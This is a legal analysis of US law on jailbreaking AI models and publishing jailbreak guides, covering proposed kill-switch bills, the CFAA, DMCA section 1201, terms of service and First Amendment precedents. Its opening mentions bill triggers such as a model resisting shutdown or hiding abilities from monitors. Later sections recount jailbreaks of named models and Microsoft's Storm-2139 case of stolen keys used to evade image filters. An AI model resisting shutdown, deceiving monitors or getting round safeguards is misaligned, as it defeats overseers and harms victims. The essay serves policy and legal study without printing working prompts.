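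The triggers include a model resisting shutdown, hiding abilities from its monitors, killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million in damage. A developer could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Controlled tests for weaknesses are exempt, so some jailbreak research would not set off a shutdown.

The sponsors mentioned the Fable 5 bypass, and a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office refers to the hacking abilities of Fable and Mythos. But Amazon's jailbreak would not obviously have met any of the reported triggers, because it caused no damage and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own. The bill would have given officials a clearer procedure in June, but they might not have had the power to use it.

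Critics worry that an administration could use a shutdown power against companies it dislikes. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order on Fable. A right of appeal would provide some protection, and Senate negotiators have discussed one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by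 mid-September.

Published descriptions of these proposals mention no offence of bypassing a safeguard or telling others how to do so. Two come close, though neither would obviously reach a person who only writes a guide. The Hawley–Murphy bill might cover someone who jailbreaks an agent and then uses it to hack, because that person could count as its operator. The AI LEAD Act would in some circumstances make a company that deploys an AI system liable if it had substantially modified the system. Virtualization Review (2026) lists altering safety restrictions among the Kill Switch Act's concerns, but this refers to a model changing its own restrictions, not to a user getting around them.

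### Open-weight models and blocked work

Duties on developers work best when the developer controls the model. A law could require stronger safeguards before an open-weight model's release, but anyone with enough skill could remove them from a downloaded copy. It could also forbid developers from releasing the files of the most dangerous models, which would reduce the risk but also limit the research and competition that open models allow. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they improve defence and transparency. Amodei disputes this.

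Many of these models also come from abroad. The British security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K3, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and got it to produce dangerous information on terrorist plots and biological weapons. US courts may struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer, and export controls don't restrict what anyone can download from China. Luta Security predicts that many foreign and open-weight models will match Fable within months. If so, regulation would protect the public mainly until those models catch up.

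Stronger safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic says that Fable's classifiers should block bug bounty work and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. Security professionals do both routinely, but a model that can't tell who has permission can't easily distinguish this work from crime. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. This reduces those customers' privacy.

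The usual remedy is to give trusted people a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. This suits large companies better than freelance researchers, and somebody has to decide whom to trust. Before Fable's launch, the US government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The company named in press accounts denied this, but the disagreement damaged officials' trust in Anthropic shortly before the jailbreak.

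## Whether using a jailbreak breaks US law

The case for punishing the author of a jailbreak guide depends partly on whether readers break the law by following it. If they do, a prosecutor can treat the guide as help with a crime. If they only break a company's rules, a ban on the guide would punish the author for explaining how to do something legal, and would be much harder to defend in court.

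According to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to convict someone of aiding and abetting, a prosecutor must prove that another person committed a crime and that the accused assisted, specifically intended to help, and had the intent that the crime itself requires. If entering a jailbreak is legal, the prosecutor needs a later crime, such as a poisoning, and must show that the guide's author meant to help with it. That intent is much easier to prove for someone who coaches a user privately than for a hobbyist.

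Two federal statutes might make jailbreaking illegal, and developers' terms of service might make it a breach of contract.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to punish hackers. One of its main offences is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Someone who logs in with a stolen password has no authorisation, while someone with a valid account exceeds theirs by getting into parts of the system that the account doesn't cover. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000.

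For years, many courts read the second phrase much more broadly, applying it to people who had lawful access but used it in a way the owner had forbidden. Henderson and Lemley (2025) recount in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that this let companies sue anyone who broke a website's terms of service. A jailbreak would probably have counted as a violation, because developers' usage policies forbid it.

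The Supreme Court rejected the wide reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department allowed officers to use the database only for police work, but his login gave him access to the record. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It compared access to gates that are either open or closed to a particular user, whatever the user's purpose.

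A lower court had already taken a similar view of terms of service. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), which considers the legal risks of auditing YouTube's recommendations, cites *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 ruling that breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the Act. The researchers in that case wanted to use fake accounts to test job websites for discrimination.

In *Van Buren*, the Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can put a computer system off limits or whether a contract or written policy can too, a question that matters a great deal for AI.

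### Whether a safeguard is a gate

Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) that a jailbreak can be hacking even after *Van Buren*. The paper treats a model's safeguards as code that limits what a user is authorized to obtain, so a user who knowingly bypasses them exceeds their authorized access.

The other parts of the offence are fairly easy to establish on this view. The user obtains information, and Kilovaty thinks it matters little whether the computer had stored it or generated it on the spot. The user also acts intentionally, since the odd wording of many jailbreaks is hard to explain as an accident. Kilovaty compares jailbreaking to SQL injection, which lawyers generally agree is illegal. In SQL injection, an attacker types commands into a website to make its database reveal or change restricted records.

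*Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025), a law review article, describes the crime as exceeding authorised access rather than having no authorisation at all. This fits jailbreakers better because they usually have a valid account. The article also proposes limiting prosecution to a small set of dangerous cases.

Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar are more doubtful. In their 2024 paper *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, they question how well the Act's idea of access fits a system that people operate by talking to it. They also worry that the legal uncertainty will deter people from testing models.

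The two sides disagree first over whether a safeguard closes off part of a computer or only limits what users may do with the part they can already access. A paying customer has permission to send prompts to the model, and a jailbreak makes the same model, on the same servers, write a different answer. If the safeguard only limits use, the jailbreaker resembles Van Buren, who ran a forbidden search on a system he was allowed to use. Henderson and Lemley read Van Buren's case this way, and think that misusing a site to which one has lawful access does not violate the Act.

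The Act's wording also makes Kilovaty's argument harder to sustain. It defines exceeding authorised access as obtaining or altering information "in the computer" that the user is not entitled to obtain or alter. A chatbot's answer about a poison fits that definition less well than a bank's stored customer records do, because the answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, and the facts in it may be in any good library. The comparison with SQL injection is also weak, because most jailbreaks don't expose anyone's private data. A jailbreak that made an AI agent hand over another customer's files would be much easier to prosecute.

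The strength of the safeguard could matter too. Kilovaty cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump" and thinks that only bypassing a real barrier is a crime. Kilovaty admits that this distinction is hard to apply to AI. It could also make the same prompt legal to use on one model and criminal to use on another, because some leading models are much easier to jailbreak than others. Users would have little way of knowing in advance which models had real barriers.

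The kind of safeguard probably matters more. A model's trained tendency to refuse looks least like a gate, because it is part of how the model behaves once the user has access. A separate classifier that blocks replies looks more like one. The rules on who may use Mythos 5 are clearly a gate, so someone who got access without approval would be an intruder regardless of what they typed afterwards.

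Kilovaty's theory also needs a way to exclude trivial cases. In *Van Buren*, the Court worried about turning ordinary computer users into criminals, and tricking a chatbot into swearing also bypasses a safeguard. Kilovaty suggests looking more closely at the user's state of mind and at what the model produced. But the Act does not distinguish dangerous from harmless information. It can make the offence a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, which is an awkward test for instructions on making a weapon. It also allows a felony charge when someone obtains information to further another crime, so a jailbreaker planning an attack could still face a serious charge, though a court would first have to accept that there had been unauthorised access.

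Prosecutors could try a different part of the Act, which forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a command. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Albert, Penney, Schneier and Siva Kumar, 2020) notes that this offence applies to outsiders and authorised users alike. Damage here means corrupting data or software, or making a system or its contents less available. An ordinary jailbreak seems unlikely to qualify, since the model and its safeguards still work as before for everyone else. Getting an AI agent to delete a company's files would be more likely to qualify.

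None of this applies to a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they have not accessed anyone else's. The Act therefore has little bearing on guides to removing such a model's safeguards.

No court had settled the dispute when Ballard Spahr reviewed the law in August 2026. Henderson and Lemley have the better reading of *Van Buren* for an ordinary jailbreak by an account holder, but relying on that reading is risky because of the question the Supreme Court left open.

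### Section 1201 and the Copyright Office

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film or the password on a program. The ban can apply even to someone with a good reason. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, gives the example of a hospital that may need the government's permission to get past a digital lock and repair its own MRI scanner.

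That permission comes from the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, the Office considered a request to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The exemption would have covered people who test models for problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

The Copyright Office denied the proposed exemption for AI security research, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. According to Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, the Office found too little evidence that section 1201 was stopping the research, and found that many of the researchers' methods did not circumvent a protection measure. Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a bug bounty company that had campaigned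 for the exemption.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three methods that, in the Office's view, do not violate section 1201 on their own:

- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after the developer has banned the old one;
- getting round limits on how many requests a user can make in a given time.

The refusal therefore helped jailbreakers more than it hurt them, because they don't need an exemption from a law that does not apply to them. The word "jailbreak" can mislead here. Jailbreaking a phone or a smart TV, the subject of one proposal in the current round, usually means breaking a digital lock on the device's software, whereas jailbreaking a chatbot usually requires only typing text.

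Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, said that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An exemption from section 1201 would not have solved that problem, because developers could still ban researchers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the government on technology policy, had supported an exemption. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, explained that the agency looks more at policy, while the Copyright Office must consider what the statute allows it to do.

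The Office's opinion is useful to someone who receives a threatening letter, but it does not bind a court. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security. But the section may also not protect models well, because it covers only copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley think that a model's outputs, and the numerical weights that determine how it behaves, mostly cannot be copyrighted.

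Section 1201 also bans trafficking in circumvention tools, so it can affect publishers as well as users. The exemptions granted every three years do not cover trafficking, so even the exemption researchers wanted would not have protected someone who sold a jailbreaking tool. But if a jailbreak prompt does not circumvent anything, software that only writes such prompts should not count as a circumvention tool. Researchers have separately challenged section 1201 under the First Amendment.

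Advocates had another chance to request an AI exemption in 2026, as disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* pointed out in June. Petitions were due on 24 August. It is unclear whether anyone filed one for AI research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says the Office sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but does not list them. Gayed counts 25 such petitions and names six of the classes, which cover subjects such as captioning, video games and repair, but not AI research.

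The Office does intend to renew the exemption for good-faith security research, along with two that let academics at non-profit institutions analyse large collections of text and data. It has confirmed that academics may use these two to compile training data for AI. Neither use is the same as testing a model's safeguards. Supporters of the new proposals have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and any exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

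### What terms of service can do

Breaking a contract is not a crime. Park and Albert explain that a person who loses a civil case may have to pay money or stop what they are doing, but cannot go to prison for it or get a criminal record. A developer whose terms forbid jailbreaking could sue a user who had agreed to them. In practice, developers suspend accounts, and Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms.

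Developers may hold back from enforcing their terms of use because the terms might not survive in court. People who use a website may not have legally agreed to its terms. Federal copyright law might also override the terms, since it pre-empts some state-law claims, including contract claims that try to create something like a copyright. Developers probably don't own what their models write, and may not own the weights, so it is unclear what they are licensing.

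These problems are greatest for terms that stop customers from building competing models. Terms against harmful use are probably easier to enforce, but the developer would still have to show what it had lost. Anthropic or Google would find it hard to put a dollar figure on its loss from a single bad answer that the user never acted on. The victim of an attack is not usually a party to the contract, so they cannot easily sue under it.

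Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in these terms being hard to enforce, because the terms discourage good-faith research and competition. They accept that this leaves developers with fewer ways to stop misuse, but would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are illegal. California's AI Transparency Act already requires some developers to attach terms on responsible use, and it may be relying on terms that no court would enforce.

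A jailbreaker who returns under a new name after an account ban also takes a greater risk under the federal hacking law, the CFAA, than one whose account is in good standing, even if the Copyright Office sees no problem under section 1201. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses.

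### The Justice Department's policy on researchers

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. It does not cover someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner. The department also said it would not bring charges merely because someone had violated a website's terms of service.

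The policy would offer more reassurance to Timm and colleagues, who tested models carefully and withheld their prompts, than to Pliny the Liberator. Someone who posts a working jailbreak within hours of a model's launch may want to improve security, but would struggle to show that they had tried to avoid harm.

The policy gives even careful researchers only limited protection. It does not bind state prosecutors, who can use their own states' hacking laws, and the department can change it at any time. Companies can still sue, so some researchers also want safe harbours from developers.

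It is also unclear how much AI research counts as security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that people test models for problems such as discrimination, inaccuracy and fake intimate images, and that existing protections may not cover this work. A jailbreak that produces attack code probably reveals a security flaw, but one that produces a racist joke may not. In late 2024 the Justice Department was considering whether to protect people who disclose flaws in AI systems, and had written to the Copyright Office calling for legal protection for AI research.

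The policy does not cover other crimes. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler warn researchers that fraud laws could apply to people who give an online service false names, email addresses or other misleading information. They list prompts to AI models as one way a researcher might deceive. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so a jailbreak would rarely qualify by itself. The risk is greater for someone who uses false details to get free access to a paid model.

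### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft brought the best-known lawsuit about bypassing an AI model's safeguards. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It later named the group Storm-2139.

Microsoft alleges that the group collected Microsoft customers' API keys, the credentials a program uses to connect to an online service, and used them to get into Azure OpenAI accounts. Members then built software that ran on the stolen keys and helped users evade an image generator's filters. According to Microsoft, they sold access to others, along with detailed instructions for producing harmful content. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

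Microsoft sued under the CFAA, section 1201, and federal trademark and racketeering law. It also brought state-law claims for interference with its property and contracts. The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations. There is no known ruling in the suit on whether evading the filters would have been illegal without the stolen keys.

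The keys make the hacking claim fairly simple, because someone who uses another person's credentials has no authorisation. The court therefore does not need to decide whether a content filter counts as a barrier to access. The group also ran a business whose customers depended on it for access to the accounts as well as for advice.

The instructions may still matter legally. Park and Albert say that publishing code becomes riskier the more specifically its author intends it for crime, and that courts will consider the context as well as the code. Instructions that come with stolen access are strong evidence of that intent. But a person who tests a prompt on their own account and posts it for free hasn't stolen credentials or sold access. Microsoft could win on every claim without a court deciding whether that person, or anyone who copies the prompt, has broken the law.

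## What the First Amendment allows

Even if Congress made jailbreaking a crime, it could not automatically punish people for explaining how to do it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against Congress and the states. It does not bind private companies, so a website can delete a jailbreak guide and a developer can ask bounty hunters to sign confidentiality agreements.

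No court is known to have ruled on a jailbreak guide. The nearest cases concern a manual for contract killers, bomb recipes, a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, and computer files that unlock DVDs or print guns. Most of the outcomes depended on what the author intended, or on whether the material works by informing a person or by operating a machine.

### The questions a court would ask

A court would first ask whether the law restricts speech at all. A guide written in English that explains a chatbot's weakness is clearly speech, but a program that attacks the chatbot automatically may not be. A prompt on its own falls somewhere between the two.

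The court would then ask whether the law targets the content of the speech, meaning its topic or message. Courts review such laws more strictly than other laws that burden speech, as the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism, Violent Extremism, and the Internet* explains. A ban on "instructions for bypassing AI safeguards" looks content-based, because a police officer would have to read a text to know whether it was illegal. The government could reply that it objects to what the text does to a machine, not to any idea in it, an argument that has worked for some kinds of code.

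The answer usually determines the level of scrutiny, or how demanding the court will be. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which few survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. Judge Pillard (2024) explains in *Matthew Green v. DOJ* that the law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden speech more than that interest requires.

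Preventing a chemical attack is a compelling interest, so the argument under strict scrutiny would be about whether a ban is necessary. A publisher would say that the government could instead require stronger safeguards, or only delay publication until the developer had fixed the flaw. The publisher would add that a ban achieves little while anyone can download a model that refuses nothing. Critics of restriction already make these policy arguments, but in court the government would have to answer them.

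The government could avoid strict scrutiny if the guide fell within an established exception, such as incitement or speech integral to crime. Courts probably would not create a new exception. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court looked for a long tradition of leaving that kind of speech unprotected, and refused to create an exception by weighing the speech's value against its harm.

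### Incitement and a murder manual

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) sets the rule on incitement. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had talked at a filmed rally about taking revenge on the government. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a state can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

Almost no jailbreak guide would meet the *Brandenburg* test. Most don't urge anyone to commit a crime, and a reader may wait months before using one. But instructions can help a criminal without urging a crime, and courts have had to decide whether *Brandenburg* protects such instructions.

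The leading case began with a triple murder in Maryland in 1993. Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's ex-wife and their disabled eight-year-old son so that Horn would inherit the $2 million the boy had received for his injuries, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Perry, who also killed the boy's nurse, had followed *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a book published by Paladin Press. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

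A federal trial court dismissed the suit in 1996, ruling that the book did not amount to incitement, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *'Hit man manual' publisher wins dismissal in murder case* (1996) reports. The Fourth Circuit revived it in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997), holding that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, whereas *Hit Man* gave detailed instructions for a particular crime. Deliberately helping a murderer is not constitutionally protected just because the help is given in words. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

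The publisher's concessions made the ruling much easier. Hauprich describes the two sides' joint statement of facts to the court in *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment*. Paladin agreed that it had intended to attract and assist criminals, had known and intended that they would use the book to plan murders for hire, and had in fact assisted Perry. It made these concessions only for its motion to end the case early. It wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected the book even if all of this was true, but it lost.

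Paladin settled in 1999, before a trial, and stopped selling the book, so no jury decided what the publisher had intended. But the Fourth Circuit said a jury could have inferred the intent even without Paladin's concessions, because the book's content and marketing seemed aimed almost entirely at criminals. That reasoning could matter for a jailbreak manual whose author denies any bad intent, though it would matter much less for a universal jailbreak that its author presents as a test of a company's claims.

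The book was still available online after the settlement. The law professor Eugene Volokh later told a Harvard audience that a Google search turned up about eight copies, according to the Berkman Center's *Crime-Facilitating Speech*.

### Speech integral to crime

A second exception covers speech integral to a crime. It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union pedlars, which would have broken state law. The union was pressing one company to commit a specific offence, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Giboney Resurrection* (2017) classes the case as "coercive solicitation".

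A legislature could avoid much of the First Amendment if it could invoke the exception simply by declaring a kind of speech illegal. Courts therefore generally look for a separate crime that the speech helps bring about. Volokh also argues on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that speech must be highly specific to count as solicitation. Otherwise, prosecutors could punish general encouragement of crime without meeting *Brandenburg*'s requirements.

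*United States v. Hansen* (2023) is the Supreme Court's most important recent decision on the point. Helaman Hansen took money from hundreds of noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to come to or live in the US illegally. Hansen argued that this wording was broad enough to cover a grandmother who told her undocumented grandson to stay.

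Volokh (2023) filed a brief in the case explaining that the exception for speech integral to crime allows the government to punish solicitation. The Court upheld the law 7 to 2, but only after reading "encourages or induces" narrowly to mean intentionally soliciting or facilitating a specific illegal act, as in the ordinary law on accomplices.

*Hansen* makes it easier to prosecute someone who writes a jailbreak guide to help with a known crime, but it gives little support to a ban that ignores intent. It also leaves open whether the government can make it a crime to encourage something that is not itself criminal. Living in the US without permission is often a civil violation and not a crime, and Hansen argued that the government could not criminalize encouraging it. The Court found it unnecessary to decide. If using a jailbreak only breaks a company's terms, a prosecutor who relied on the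 jailbreak alone would have to overcome Hansen's argument, but one who could tie the guide to a planned poisoning would not.

### Bomb-making and the author's intent

Congress has written one law on dangerous instructions that closely follows these cases. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, passed in 1999, covers teaching people to make or use explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. It creates two offences, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years:

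- teaching or distributing the information to anyone, including the general public, with the intent that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence;
- teaching or giving it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

These mental elements keep the law from covering chemistry textbooks, mining manuals and much military history. They also mean that the same recipe can be legal for one person to share and criminal for another. An author who posts a recipe to the public and only suspects that some reader will misuse it commits neither offence.

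Courts have rarely tested the law. Volokh (2004), in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, cites the case of Austin, a website operator who posted information on explosives and pleaded guilty in 2002. Because of the plea, no court had to decide whether the First Amendment protected him.

Section 842(p) would cover some jailbreak guides. A manual on using a chatbot to design a bomb, written for would-be attackers, would contain information on making explosives. A universal jailbreak might contain no such information, even if a model supplied plenty in response. A prosecutor could argue that the prompt is "information pertaining to" a weapon because it leads to instructions for making one, but a court might well find that connection too remote.

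An older federal law sets a lower standard, making it a crime to teach others to make or use firearms or explosives "knowing or having reason to know" that someone will use them unlawfully in a civil disorder. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of militants who had taught explosives-making for what they called the coming revolution. They were training a particular group for a particular purpose, so the case only weakly supports punishing someone who carelessly posts instructions to strangers.

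The intent requirement has already helped overturn a conviction for publishing a computer security flaw. Bret McDanel emailed his former employer's customers about a weakness in its messaging service and was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2003, after he had served his sentence, the government asked the appeals court to reverse the conviction. According to Volokh, prosecutors maintained that publishing a flaw could violate the Act, but only if the publisher meant to help people break in rather than to get the flaw fixed. They conceded that they had not proved McDanel intended to help people break in. His case is probably the closest American precedent for a jailbreak guide, though it rests on the government's concession and not on a free speech ruling.

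*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows that speakers can sometimes be punished for what they know, even without intent to further terrorism. Federal law forbids knowingly giving training or expert advice to a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach Kurdish militants to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court accepted that the law restricted speech based on its content, since it covered advice that imparted a specific skill but not general knowledge. It still upheld the law 6–3, largely because any help could free a terrorist group's resources for violence or make the group look more legitimate.

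The law applies even to defendants who did not want to further terrorism, as long as they knew whom they were helping. But the Court stressed that it covers only speech to, under the direction of, or in coordination with designated terrorist groups, not independent advocacy. It therefore covers a person who trains Boko Haram, which the US designated in 2013, in jailbreaking, but not someone with no connection to the group who posts the same lesson online, even if its members read it.

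*Holder* also weakens the case for a general ban on jailbreak guides. A law that allowed people to discuss AI safety but forbade them to teach the specific skill of bypassing a safeguard would draw the same kind of line as the law in *Holder*, so a court would probably treat it as content-based. The government would then have to defend the law without the deference that judges give it on national security and foreign terrorism.

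### The Progressive and its hydrogen bomb

The government can also try to stop a guide before it is published. Courts are especially hostile to such prior restraints, because no one can find out whether a blocked article would have been harmless. The Supreme Court suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that a court could block publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, but in 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the decision, suggested that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication.

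The strongest precedent for suppressing technical instructions is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist with no access to classified documents, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. When the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to print his article, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats such information as restricted even if a private citizen works it out independently.

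Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only restrict the magazine's right to publish.

The injunction lasted about six months. Researchers found that the government had left related weapons reports on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos. Then a computer programmer wrote a letter describing much of the same design, and a newspaper in Madison printed it in September. The government dropped the case, the appeals court dismissed the appeal without ruling on the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. By suing, the government had also publicly confirmed that Morland had got important parts of the design right.

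A jailbreak would be even harder to contain, since it may be only a few paragraphs long and others can often find it themselves. But the government would have one argument that it lacked in 1979, when nobody could have made the world safe from hydrogen bombs during a six-month injunction. A developer may be able to block a jailbreak in weeks, so an order that lasted only until then might be useful.

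A 2008 case suggests that even a brief court order is hard to make useful. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to describe flaws in Boston's transit cards at the hacker conference DEF CON. The transit authority obtained a temporary restraining order the day before the talk, but attendees already had the slides. The authority also filed the students' confidential report in the public court record. Ten days later, another judge declined to extend the order, finding that the federal hacking law probably did not apply to giving a talk.

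### From encryption to gun files

Whether computer code is speech became a serious legal question in the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, won in the Ninth Circuit in 1999, although the court later withdrew the opinion. As Krause (2026) recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which is for machines. It found that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check them.

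In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court still allowed the government to regulate what code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) applied this approach to a program for unlocking DVDs. Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted the program online, and film studios sued under section 1201's ban on trafficking in circumvention tools. The Second Circuit agreed that code can communicate ideas between programmers. But it upheld an injunction against Corley because the ban applied to the program's ability to unlock a disc, not to anything it expressed. The injunction also barred him from knowingly linking to other sites that offered the program.

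In Matthew Green's challenge to section 1201, the courts treated a book and a device differently. Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to sell an academic book on getting past access controls. His fellow plaintiff, the inventor Andrew Huang, wanted to sell a device that would let people copy and edit protected video. The courts found that the trafficking ban did not cover Green's book, because circumvention was neither its only significant use nor the purpose for which he would market it. The ban did cover Huang's device, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2022 that the law "easily survive[s]" intermediate scrutiny.

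Two years later, the same court rejected a broader attack on the whole section. Pillard explains that challengers who want a law struck down as overbroad must show that its unconstitutional uses are realistic and far out of proportion to its legitimate ones. The court considered selling a circumvention tool no more expressive than selling lock picks to people who want to break into bookshops. This reasoning could support a ban on jailbreaking tools, but a ban on jailbreak guides would be more like a ban on Green's book.

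The newest rulings involve files for printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed, a Texas company known for a printable plastic pistol, challenged the law. It compared its files to blueprints and technical manuals (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*).

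In February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of the suit. It accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" gets no protection. A court must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates. The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had not explained what its various files did or expressed and had turned down a chance to do so.

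The Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the decision "a new test and a new obstacle". The decision puts the burden on the publisher to show that code is expressive before the government has to justify restricting it. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response in September. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and by early December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

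### Whether a prompt is prose or a tool

A jailbreak prompt has features of both. Most prompts are in ordinary language, which a reader can understand, discuss and learn from. Researchers may need the exact wording to reproduce a result, just as Bernstein's colleagues needed his source code. But many people paste a prompt into a chatbot to make something happen, without ever reading it closely, and some automatically generated jailbreaks contain strings of characters that mean nothing to a human.

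*Corley* helps the government here. The Second Circuit had held that giving commands to a computer is not protected speech, even when a brief human action, such as a click, is involved. Pasting a jailbreak into a chatbot is similar to giving such a command. But the person who posted the jailbreak was communicating with other people, and *Corley* treated such communication as speech even when it consisted of code.

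Volokh notes that even if the law treats source code as a machine part, an English description of the same algorithm is dangerous only because it communicates with people. That distinction works for software but not for jailbreak prompts, which can be written in English and be dangerous because they communicate with a machine.

Cases on defective publications offer another comparison. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots rely on them mechanically, as they would on a compass. But in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit treated a mushroom guide as expression, even though readers who trusted it had become critically ill. A prompt with an explanation of why it works resembles the mushroom guide, while one that people use without reading is more like the chart. A court could reasonably treat the explanation as fully protected and the bare prompt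 as closer to code, subject to intermediate scrutiny.

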